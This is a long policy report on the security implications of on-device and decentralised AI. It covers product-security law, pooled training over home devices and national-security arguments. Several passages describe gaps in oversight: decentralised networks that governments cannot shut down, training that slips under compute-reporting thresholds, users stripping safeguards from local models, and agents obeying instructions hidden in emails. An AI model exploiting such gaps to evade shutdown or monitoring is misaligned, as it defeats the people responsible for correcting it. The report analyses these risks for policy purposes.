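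This scenario is conjecture. It requires artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a person can), large numbers of strong, mobile machines, and a flaw or supplier common to many of them. Vermeer and colleagues count driverless cars, drones and household robots together, but the relevant number is far smaller, because an update can't give a robot vacuum cleaner arms or let it carry explosives. They think the benefits of robots outweigh the risks in most settings, and existing security practices could reduce those risks if manufacturers applied them properly.

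Two cases give parts of the argument firmer support. XCPE's operators could add functions remotely to more than a million products. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids made by the Chinese company Unitree. It let someone nearby take full control of a robot, which could then infect others within range. Few homes have such robots yet, so manufacturers can still design them to accept only authenticated updates and build in hardware limits on force and speed that software can't override. Vermeer and colleagues also recommend specialised robots over general-purpose ones, because an intruder can do less with a machine built for one job.

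### What product-security law covers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is the broadest law on the security of connected products, covering both hardware and software. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and any flaw that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties, such as designing products securely and fixing their flaws, apply from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026).

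The Act covers some on-device AI more clearly than it covers hosted AI. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, guidance that the European Commission published in July 2026 treats an app installed on a phone as a product under the Act, but not a program that runs remotely and that the user only visits. In a presentation at Germany's Hasso Plattner Institute, Garberding (2026) counts AI systems as products under the Act and describes component lists that record a model's design and training data alongside ordinary software. It is less clear whether the Act covers a file of model weights on its own, because the Act defines software as computer code and weights are numbers.

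Who must fix a model therefore depends on how it reached the device. A phone maker must fix the model it builds in, and an app developer must fix the model inside its app. If the owner downloads free weights separately, probably no one has to fix them. The computer's manufacturer didn't supply the weights, and the Act mostly exempts free open-source software that its developer doesn't supply commercially. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services may or may not be exempt.

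The Act deals with weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, which plausibly includes an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email. It is much less likely to cover a model that gives bad medical advice without an attacker's involvement. Even a willing developer may struggle to repair a model's weights, because retraining can reduce an unwanted behaviour without removing it. Owners may never hear that a repaired version exists, and those who do have to download a new file of several gigabytes.

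The Act generally requires manufacturers to support a product for at least five years, or for its expected lifetime if that is shorter. When support ends, they no longer have to fix flaws but must still report those they know attackers are exploiting, as Addleshaw Goddard notes. Authorities could therefore learn that criminals are taking over an old home robot while no one has a duty to repair it. Only the reporting duty applies to products sold before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them. These products include the hundreds of millions of AI-capable phones and computers that people already own.

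Old devices can stay dangerous for years. Fortinet's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026) describes a botnet, active since July 2026, that reuses Mirai's published code and exploits flaws dating back as far as 2007.

The United Kingdom's rules are narrower but have applied since April 2024. They ban the universal default passwords that let Mirai spread. They also require manufacturers to provide a contact for reporting flaws and to say how long security updates will last, but they don't set a minimum period. They cover phones but exempt most laptops and desktops, which are the consumer devices that can run the largest models. A built-in model counts at most as part of the product's software, and the rules don't mention model weights that the owner adds.

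The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary label for wireless household products such as cameras and baby monitors. The Federal Communications Commission created it in 2024 so that buyers could recognise products that meet basic security standards and see how long the manufacturer will support them. It isn't meant for phones, computers or downloadable AI models. UL Solutions, the company leading the programme, withdrew in December 2025.

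All three schemes work best with careless manufacturers that will improve if a rule or label gives them a reason. Videostrong was dishonest, and its boxes passed a security review designed to catch such malware. Product-security law can let regulators remove such products from sale, but only after someone discovers the deception. Cheap devices sold online from abroad are also hard to intercept.

When owners install model weights themselves, the most practical way to address flaws may be through the program that runs the weights. SentinelOne calls for ways to report flaws in open models and coordinate a response after release. A program such as Ollama could check a public list of flawed models and warn the owner when a safer version is available. This wouldn't require reporting anyone's conversations, but owners who wanted the flawed version could ignore the warning.

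## Pooling consumer devices to train or run large models

Devices that are harmless individually could pose a much greater risk if their owners joined them into one large computer. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) notes that many proposals for monitoring AI depend on training over the internet staying far behind training in data centres. Those proposals would have a large gap if millions of home devices could work together as a hidden supercomputer.

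*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policy debates often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates a run across several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many parties contribute computers and no central body is in charge. Both use the same techniques to cope with slow connections. Distributed training mainly helps the largest companies, which struggle to get enough electricity at one site, and a government can still regulate the company running it. With decentralised training, there may be no such company to regulate. As of 2025, however, no project had removed every central part, so the runs that people call decentralised are only partly so.

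### Why home connections are too slow

In the simplest method, data parallelism, every machine holds a full copy of the model and trains on its own share of the text. After each batch, each machine calculates a gradient, a list of how much each weight should change. The machines average their gradients and apply the same update, so their copies stay identical.

Epoch AI calculated how long this would take for a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second (Mbps). The gradient has one 32-bit number per parameter, and each machine has to send one gradient and receive one:

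2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 updates. The machines would spend about 5,000 years exchanging data for those updates. Each exchange would take less than ten minutes only if the model had no more than about 600 million parameters.

### Exchanging less data

The biggest saving comes from communicating less often. With a method called DiLoCo, each machine trains alone for up to 500 steps and then shares only the total change to its weights. This cuts the traffic 500-fold, which would reduce the 5,000 years to ten.

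However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them works less well as more machines take part. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one machine to eight reduced quality as much as losing a third of the training compute. It estimates that a run on 10,000 machines would need six times as much compute as a centralised one for the same result, though this is a long extrapolation from eight machines. Kryś and colleagues interpret the same experiments more optimistically, because DiLoCo worked better for larger models and sometimes beat ordinary training.

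Machines can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run in which machines sent only the 64 largest changes in every block of 4,096. Each change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block took 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machines exchanged updates only once every 30 steps, which brings the total saving to about 4,400-fold. The same method would cut the 5,000 years to about 14 months if each machine had to download only one combined update. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloaded everyone else's updates, which is manageable with 20 participants but not with thousands.

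Compression discards information, but most methods limit the loss by storing the discarded changes and adding them to later updates. The effect on capability so far looks modest. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, a 2024 training run that combined DiLoCo with 8-bit compression, produced a model roughly as capable as a centrally trained one that used similar compute. But developers have yet to test many of these techniques together or on a very large model.

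### Splitting a model across devices

Under data parallelism, each machine must hold the whole model, and training takes far more memory than inference because the machine also stores a gradient and running averages for each weight. A common setup needs 16 bytes per parameter, so a 16 GB gaming card that can run a model with 24 billion parameters could train one with only about 1 billion.

The alternative is to give each device a few of the model's layers and have it pass its intermediate results to the next device. This lets small devices train a large model, but they have to communicate constantly. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion parameters and 32 layers. At 100 Mbps, one set of intermediate results takes 5 seconds to send, so a single pass through the model takes nearly three minutes, and training needs hundreds of thousands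 of passes.

Pluralis, a start-up that organises volunteer training, shrinks these results 100-fold by restricting the form they can take. The company found little loss of quality in a model with 8 billion parameters. Larger models also suit this approach better, because doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that devices exchange but quadruples the arithmetic they do between exchanges.

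Unreliable devices are harder to deal with. In Pluralis's public run in 2025, machines dropped out so often that some could average their updates with only a tenth of their peers. Copies of the same layer then drifted apart, and the software had to realign them every five steps. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) tried to make machines less dependent on one another by training each block of a small model separately. In their simulations, quality held up when 86% of updates arrived on time but dropped sharply when fewer than roughly 60% did. Waiting longer for late updates raised the share that arrived but slowed training.

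### What pooled training has achieved

The table below covers the best-known runs whose model size and training data are public. Its compute estimates use the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, two to produce an output and four to calculate the gradient.

| Run | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100 data-centre chips |
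| Node0-7.5B (September 2025) | 7.5 billion | 2 × 10²¹ | Over 1,700 consumer-grade cards |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10²³ | About 135 B200 data-centre chips at a time |
| Pluralis-8B (May 2026) | 8 billion | 3 × 10²² | Home and rented machines, most of them supplied by Pluralis |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 48 rented A100 data-centre chips |
| Pluralis-13B (September 2026) | 13 billion | 5 × 10²¹ | Home and rented machines |

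Covenant-72B used by far the most compute, and anyone could join without permission. But each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. Cruz works for a rival project and has a reason to stress this, but the hardware requirement comes from Lidin and colleagues. They also report that exchanging updates took only 70 seconds per round, assuming upload speeds of at most 110 Mbps. Each update was about 2 GB, which would take over two minutes to upload at that speed, so the participants' connections were probably faster.

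The Orion-100B training run had the largest model, but the company stopped it after two days and only 1.1 billion tokens because of the cost. The run showed that chips in five data centres could train a model of that size at about 65% of normal speed. The project aims to use consumer machines later.

Only Pluralis made much use of consumer cards. Going by the model sizes and token counts in Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, the compute used in its largest run grew 15-fold in eight months. However, a live dashboard for Pluralis-8B showed the company supplying 92% of the computing power and outside contributors 8%. If that split held for the whole run, contributors provided about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, only about a quarter more than the total used for Node0-7.5B. The dashboard showed the entire network running at 28,420 trillion operations per second, equivalent to about 29 H100 chips.

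The resulting models are years behind. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B from 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, judged that it would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed a little old-fashioned by 2026. Its chat version scored 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro. EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on one gaming graphics card, had scored 82% the year before. The two tests weren't run identically, but that doesn't explain such a large difference. Anyone who wants a capable model without a company's supervision can download a much better one.

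### Epoch AI's forecast and the runs of 2026

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. The largest decentralised runs, at 6 × 10²² to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, were about 1,000 times smaller than frontier runs. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI didn't expect bandwidth to prevent this, but it doubted that decentralised projects could gather enough hardware, so it didn't expect them to catch up this decade.

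Growth in 2026 appears to have been far slower than the earlier trend. Another 20-fold increase would have produced a run of around 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B's total is within the range Epoch AI had already given for earlier projects, and none of the later runs in the table came close to that total.

One donation of data-centre computing has supported a larger training run than any volunteer network has. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes an openly documented run that uses computing donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model uses 23 billion parameters per token and was due to finish its main training on 1 December after 18 trillion tokens. This training takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

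The network behind Covenant-72B has announced a training run for a trillion-parameter model, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). By then the team that built Covenant-72B had left, dismissing the network's decentralisation as theatre. A model from the project's new operators, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, has 10 billion parameters.

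### How much computing power home devices could supply

The best precedent for a large volunteer pool is Folding@home, in which people's computers simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers of the time combined. At that rate, it would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Epoch AI compares that total to the compute used to train GPT-4 and Llama 3, which were a generation behind the frontier by 2025.

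This is only an order-of-magnitude guide. Folding@home's computers worked on separate simulations and didn't have to exchange gradients, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying its raw total to AI. Pluralis's network, for example, used only 20.5% of its chips' theoretical speed, compared with 40% in a data centre. However, gaming cards have become much faster since Folding@home's peak.

Epoch AI also considers Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a data centre that could train a model using 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. But Bitcoin's specialised chips can't train AI models. The comparison shows how much hardware people will buy when they expect to profit from it, but it provides little evidence about the devices already in people's homes.

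Totals for those devices can overstate how much AI computing they could supply. Tim Sweeney, head of the company that makes Fortnite, has claimed that its players' computers and consoles amount to 30 gigawatts of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts all the AI chips sold by the major suppliers at just over 10 gigawatts. But Zuhair notes in *Fortnite Gamers' PCs Have More Combined Compute Than the Top 500 Supercomputers* that Sweeney's figure counts every player, though they never all play at once. Gigawatts also measure electrical power, and consoles and older graphics cards do far less AI arithmetic per watt than data-centre chips.

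A rough calculation for gaming cards shows how quickly the usable total shrinks. It starts with the 44.8 million cards sold in 2025, each assumed to do a tenth of the work of an H100. The memory share comes from Steam's hardware survey and the efficiency from Pluralis's network, while the figures for participation and hours are illustrative.

| Assumption, added to those above it | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
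|---|---|
| Every card runs all day | 4.5 million |
| Only the 36% with at least 16 GB of memory are suitable | 1.6 million |
| 1% of their owners take part | 16,000 |
| Each card is available for eight hours a day | 5,400 |
| The network is half as efficient as a data centre | 2,700 |

If 1 per cent of owners took part, the pool would have about 160,000 cards, compared with Folding@home's peak of 280,000 graphics processors. In 100 days it could perform roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, about half the Folding@home estimate. The largest data centres of late 2025 had around 300,000 H100-equivalents, over 100 times the pool's computing power.

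The number of owners who take part makes the biggest difference. If every owner of a suitable card joined, the pool would in theory nearly match one of those data centres. A state that stockpiled cards, or a criminal who hijacked them, wouldn't have to persuade owners to join but would still face the technical limits.

Most owners have little reason to join. An RTX 5090 running at full power for 100 days uses 1,380 kilowatt-hours, which costs $276 at 20 cents each, and its owner can't play games in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* reports that some companies want to pay gamers to use their computers, but the companies' profitability is unproven. They can't pay much, because their customers could rent data-centre chips instead. Orion-100B's organisers rented A100 chips with 80 GB of memory for $1.25 an hour.

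Phones are far more numerous but even less suitable. A phone running at full speed soon gets hot and drains its battery, so it could realistically contribute only while charging. It also has less memory than a good gaming card, and even an expensive phone reads its memory at about 1/23 the speed of an RTX 5090.

### Running large models on pooled devices

Pooled inference is easier than pooled training because the devices never exchange gradients. In BigScience's *Petals*, volunteers' devices form a chain, with each one running part of an open-weight model and passing its results to the next. Petals can generate up to 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is enough for a chat. Longer tasks are slow because each token has to pass through the whole chain before the next one can start. At that speed, an agent task of 110,000 tokens would take about five hours.

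Toth and Oprisa avoid much of this delay with a design that produces a whole passage in one trip along the chain. They tested it over the internet with up to 76 billion parameters split across three machines, but the machines had data-centre chips.

A few computers in one room are a more practical pool, because short cables carry data much faster than the internet does. Nvidia (2026) describes running frontier-class models on eight of its DGX Spark desktops. Each has 128 GB of memory, for a total of 1,024 GB, which is more than enough for GLM-5.2, the 377 GB open-weight model that AISI tested on cyberattacks. The eight machines cost tens of thousands of dollars, too much for most households but not for a small criminal group. For people with ordinary hardware, Nvidia has released a free program that links idle computers in a home, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's PAIR software turns idle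 home computers into a local AI cluster* (2026).

Pooling works best when the devices need little coordination. For example, a thousand gaming cards can each run a small model and generate a different text at the same time. Developers can use pooled devices this way in reinforcement learning, which teaches models to reason. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the trainer uses the scores to adjust the model's weights. Generating the attempts is ordinary inference, which the devices can do separately, and it can take up most of the computing.

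In 2025 the company behind INTELLECT-1 used more than 800 machines to generate attempts for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a similar run in which consumer Macs sent their attempts to a separate trainer, and the model's success rate on unseen problems rose from 29% to 63%. But Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, although pooling may not have been the cause. Home devices can therefore help improve an existing model long before they can train a competitive one from scratch.

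### Networks without an off-switch

Kryś and colleagues warn that fully decentralised networks could leave governments unable to shut down a dangerous model. In a peer-to-peer network, devices coordinate directly with one another and take over the work of any that leave, so a government has no company or central server to act against. Publishing a model's weights doesn't limit governments as much, because anyone who wants to run a large model for many users still needs a data centre, and its owner can turn the machines off.

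Real projects still have several such chokepoints. In Covenant-72B, a validator program selected which participants' updates to include in each round, and participants exchanged updates through a storage service run by the internet company Cloudflare. Node0-7.5B had an "authorizer" that controlled which machines could join. An order to the organisers or the storage provider would probably have interrupted either run. But developers are removing some of these central parts. In Pluralis-13B, participants sent intermediate results directly to each other and no longer relied on central machines to pass them on.

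A network that runs a model is also easier to monitor than a home computer running its own copy because, as *Beyond Training* notes, only the network has an identity that an authority can watch.

The main reply to the off-switch argument is that the most advanced models will stay in data centres. Kryś and colleagues expect the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, to keep their lead because they can adopt any useful technique a decentralised project invents. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes researchers who broadly agree. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI considered it almost impossible to train a frontier model on ordinary computers. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz noted that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power, so governments have few companies to monitor. The article adds that reinforcement learning needs less communication between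 machines, so it could make training harder to monitor, though Erdil called this highly uncertain.

This reply applies only to frontier models, and a model that is a few years behind may still be dangerous. For now, decentralised training adds little to this danger, because better open-weight models are already free to download. It would matter much more if companies stopped publishing weights, since volunteers could continue to build new models. Kryś and colleagues also warn that low-communication training could help developers evade reporting rules based on compute thresholds.

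Supporters of decentralised training see the lack of central control as its main benefit. Pluralis' *A Third Path: Protocol Learning* argues that today's open models depend on rich companies giving them away, and that outsiders have no part in making them. Kryś and colleagues add that collectively owned models could keep power from concentrating in a few companies or countries. People might also let a model learn from private data, such as conversations or recordings from their cars, if the data never left their own devices. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralisation is good overall, but they think governments may not need to intervene if these models stay well behind the frontier and defences improve enough.

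## What on-device AI changes for national security

Governments usually manage a dangerous technology by watching the few places that make or supply it. Kembery argues that small, open-weight and decentralised models weaken this approach because regulators find them harder to see and control, though Kembery thinks governments still have options. A stronger version of the argument holds that on-device AI ends a state's ability to manage dangerous AI. It rests on four premises:

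1. Dangerous abilities fit on consumer devices.
2. They arrive there before defences are ready.
3. The state can neither see nor stop their use.
4. The advantages of larger actors, such as better models and more computing power, don't make up for this.

The claim needs all four. If one of them fails for a particular danger, the state keeps some way of managing that danger.

### Which dangerous abilities fit

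Phones and gaming graphics cards can already run models that write fraudulent messages or make fake nudes. They can't yet run a model that carries out a long attack on a network on its own, but small models are improving so quickly that this will probably change.

In biology, a dangerous model may be small from the start. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, note that AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. GPT-3, a language model from the same year, took a thousand times as much. They think tools similar to AlphaFold could help someone design a biological weapon, although the person would still have to make it.

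The first premise is therefore true of some dangers now and may become true of others.

### Who gets a new ability first

Pilz and colleagues also explain how AI abilities spread. In their model, an AI system's performance depends on how much its developer spends on training compute and how efficiently that spending turns into performance. Efficiency rises as chips get cheaper and algorithms improve. Training a program to recognise 93% of the pictures in a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

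Rising efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders also advance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) described the same two effects earlier for more efficient use of training data.

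Suppose a new ability costs $100 million to train today and the cost halves every year. A leading company with $100 million can train it immediately, a firm with $10 million can after a little over three years, and a hobbyist with $10,000 can after about 13. By then the leading company's $100 million buys 10,000 times as much training as it did at the start, so the hobbyist has the original ability but is still behind the frontier.

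This example assumes that people can use only models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that open weights remove this barrier. The hobbyist then only has to run the model, so the wait shrinks from 13 years to the time it takes for an equally capable model to fit on a home computer. For many abilities, that now takes less than a year.

The leading company still develops new capabilities before others do, which gives defenders some warning. Anthropic's Mythos, for example, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, according to Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing* (2026). In a test on Firefox, it wrote 181 working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw), while the previous best model wrote two, as OpenText's *AI broke vulnerability management* reports. Anthropic gave Mozilla and other selected organisations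 early access so they could fix flaws first.

### When the head start doesn't help

The warning period starts only when someone notices that a model has a dangerous ability. Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may miss such an ability in testing and learn of it after the public has the model. If small models take eight months to catch up and the developer needs five months to discover the danger and tell the government, defenders have three months left.

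Narrow models such as AlphaFold can take little compute to train, so the first developer of a dangerous one may not be a large company that governments are watching.

Some abilities have a ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy by the early 2000s, so spending more on them now improves them very little. Short political messages may be close to a ceiling too, since Hackenburg and colleagues found the best models barely more persuasive than much smaller ones. Near a ceiling, the larger actor's remaining advantage is that it can run many more copies, for example to scan every message on a network for fraud.

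A better model may also provide no defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. This is the hardest case for relying on the performance effect, because a single successful attack by a weak actor can defeat a state that owns the best model in the world.

### Attack and defence in cyber conflict

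The balance between attackers and defenders is less one-sided for cyberattacks. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) collected nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders, then considered how AI would affect each. Lohn concluded that the subject is too varied for a single answer.

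Defenders have an advantage over intruders because they choose the hardware on their own networks. They can run a large model and let it read every file, while an intruder must either use a small model on the victim's machines or send data to a larger one outside, which may trigger an alarm. Better small models weaken this advantage, because an intruder's program could make more decisions without outside contact. The advantage doesn't apply to attackers who search for flaws in open-source software, since they can do that on their own computers.

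The best-known argument that attackers have the advantage is that they need to succeed only once. Lohn imagines a strong defending model that finds and fixes a million weaknesses and a weak attacking model that finds a thousand. If the defending model missed even one of those thousand, the attacker has a way in.

The chance that an attacker with a weaker model finds an opening depends on whether its model and the defender's find the same weaknesses. Suppose the defender has fixed 99.9% of all weaknesses and the attacker finds a random sample of 1,000. The chance that all 1,000 have been fixed is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one opening. If the defender's model instead finds everything the attacker's model can find, and the defender fixes it all, the attacker will find no opening.

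Layers of defence also lower an attacker's chance of success. In the random case, an attack that needs three unfixed weaknesses instead of one would have only about an 8% chance. Attackers can try again, but Lohn notes that failed attempts may reveal their methods and equipment.

The fourth premise therefore fails for many cyberattacks, provided that defenders fix the flaws their better models find. Lohn expected fixing them to be the difficult part. A patch (a software update that fixes a flaw) is often quick to write, but installing it takes much longer because it may require a restart or break something else.

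### Whether patches arrive in time

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of software flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the total for 2025. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories a month before June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026).

Attackers have used only a small fraction of these flaws. They had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws when Microsoft published them (Hinton, 2026, *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*). Hinton also reports that disclosures rose 105% in a year, while additions to the US government's list of flaws confirmed in attacks rose 37%. Additions therefore fell by about a third relative to disclosures. This is encouraging, but the list leaves out undetected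 attacks, and criminals may still exploit flaws disclosed this autumn.

When attackers choose a flaw, they move quickly. According to the security company Rapid7, 71% of exploitation starts within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

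Repairs are far slower. *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026) compares two long-running sets of figures. In data from the security company Mandiant, attackers on average first used a flaw 63 days after its patch was released in 2018–19, but seven days before the patch in 2025. In data from another firm, Edgescan, organisations have consistently taken about 48 to 76 days to fix serious flaws in web software.

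Mandiant's average covers only flaws that someone exploited, while Edgescan's covers serious flaws whether or not anyone exploited them, so the numbers don't mean that attackers get into every system weeks before its owner repairs it. But Mandiant's negative average means that prompt patching often comes too late, so defenders also need ways to contain an intruder.

It is hard to say how much of this speed comes from AI, and attackers were getting faster long before 2026. Townsend reports that Rapid7 saw AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked, though investigators can't always recognise it. AI may also be turning up more serious flaws. Google's analysts found that flaws discovered with AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely on a victim's machine, according to *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026).

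Patching faster takes more staff and may cause outages. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix flaws that Mythos had found. A small hospital or water company can't do that. In November, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the National Security Agency within about a week, and reporting has linked them to rushed patches.

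Experts disagree about what comes next. Talos, the security research group behind Hinton's figures, expects disclosures to level off once AI has worked through old code, and Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, sees signs that the number of patches has peaked. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of security, warned in November that worse was coming and that operators of critical infrastructure would run out of time to patch.

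Frontier models in data centres, not home computers, drove most of this search for flaws. The backlog still matters for on-device AI, because a skilled reader can tell from a published patch where the flaw was, and a model too weak to discover a flaw may be good enough to exploit one that others have described. The second premise is therefore most plausible for organisations that patch slowly, since they may still be running flawed software when local models become able to attack it.

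### What police and intelligence agencies lose and keep

Local models deprive police and intelligence agencies of the help that hosting companies can give. Lohn notes that this can be true even if the developer keeps the weights secret, because a company that sells a closed model for use on customers' own devices can do little to monitor it. Agencies have other methods, but few are full replacements:

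| What agencies can use with a hosted model | What happens when the model is local | What agencies can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Records of what a suspect asked | No company has them | Files on a seized device, messages, purchases and witnesses |
| Company reports on misuse by many users | No company sees the wider pattern | Reports from victims, banks and security firms |
| Account bans | The user needs no account | Arrest, or bans on the platforms where the crime happens |
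| An order to shut down the service | Existing copies keep working | Seizure of the websites and servers that the crime relies on |
| Pressure on a few companies to add safeguards | Users can remove safeguards | Controls on dangerous materials |

Hosted services never provided a complete record of AI use. Lohn notes that a large company may have too many users to check them all, and people can switch to a less careful provider, perhaps in a hostile country. Even hostile countries might agree to stop their companies from serving terrorists, but such an agreement wouldn't affect a model already on a terrorist's laptop.

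The most serious loss is early warning, because the alternatives in the right-hand column mostly help after an agency has a suspect or a victim. Police can search a seized computer for the model, the saved conversations and whatever the suspect made, unless the suspect has encrypted or deleted them. They can't search millions of computers to find out who is planning something, but the provider of a hosted service could have alerted them at that stage.

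On-device AI most affects the detection of people who act alone. When they had to recruit an expert, an agency could intercept their messages, or the expert could inform the police. A person who gets the same help from a local model avoids both risks, though they may still have to buy equipment, test a weapon or contact a victim, any of which could expose them.

Attacks over the internet leave more evidence. In May 2026, Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* described the first case in which the company believed an attacker had used AI to develop an exploit for an unknown flaw. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, but Google thinks that discovering it may have prevented this.

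Google believes AI helped write the code because it contained too many explanatory comments and an invented severity rating, both typical of AI, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). An attacker could easily delete such clues, and they don't identify the attacker or show whether the model was local. But the case shows that defenders can catch an AI-assisted attack without any record of the attacker's conversation with the model.

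Investigators can also follow money, stolen data and the servers that control an attack, and intelligence agencies can intercept the attackers' communications. Lohn expects these methods to keep working, but thinks AI could make attackers harder to tell apart. Groups that use the same model may produce programs that look alike, and a group could ask its model to imitate a rival's style. A popular open-weight model would add to this problem.

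For biological and chemical weapons, controls are most dependable when they apply to physical materials. Pilz and colleagues mention restrictions on laboratory equipment and checks by companies that make DNA to order. A supplier can refuse a dangerous order without knowing whether the customer used a hosted model, a local one or a textbook. This approach doesn't work for fake images and fraudulent messages, which require no such materials.

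The third premise is thus too broad. A state usually can't see someone using a local model or stop the model from answering, but it can often detect or interrupt what the person does next.

### Security benefits of local AI

Local models can work without a remote server, which makes them hard to control but also useful in emergencies. *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, describes how this helps armed forces. Both sides in Ukraine jam radio links and satellite navigation, which can cut off a unit from its headquarters. A radar that identifies drones by itself keeps working when that happens.

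Sending less data also makes troops harder to find. Ukrainian forces repeatedly struck Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, and radio signals help reveal where command posts are. Some drones in Ukraine already carry processors that let them coordinate routes and attacks as a group without a distant server.

A drone with on-device AI can keep operating after it loses contact with its commander, but the commander can no longer correct its mistakes. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but not continuous human oversight. CSIS recommends combining central command with limited local autonomy.

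Power and water companies can benefit in similar ways. In 2024, US officials revealed that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had kept long-term access to American utilities to prepare for sabotage. If an attack cut a substation or water plant off from its control centre, on-site AI could still shut equipment down safely or adjust valves to keep water pressure stable. Rules aimed at all local AI could therefore make essential services more fragile. However, many of these systems use small models built for one task, so they are weak evidence for letting everyone run a powerful general model.

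For ordinary people, local AI avoids large central stores of private data. This may become more important because, Lohn warns, AI models that track what their owners say and prefer will be attractive targets for hackers.

Privacy from the state is also a benefit of on-device AI, because the records that help police find a terrorist can help an authoritarian government find its critics. When a model runs locally, neither an authoritarian government nor a democratic one with a warrant has a central record to demand.

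### Non-proliferation or wide access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a prominent case for keeping dangerous AI from spreading. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang leads Meta's AI work. The paper compares AI chips to uranium, which governments restricted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and argues that even rival countries share an interest in keeping capable AI from terrorists.

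One proposal combines three methods. Governments would track high-end AI chips and stop smuggling. Developers would protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. AI companies would detect and refuse malicious requests, as DNA suppliers do with orders for known pathogens.

All three work best on data-centre chips, secret weights and hosted services. None of them stops a gaming card from running a model that someone has already published. For consumer devices, this strategy can at most delay the spread of an ability, and only while every developer with that ability keeps it out of published models.

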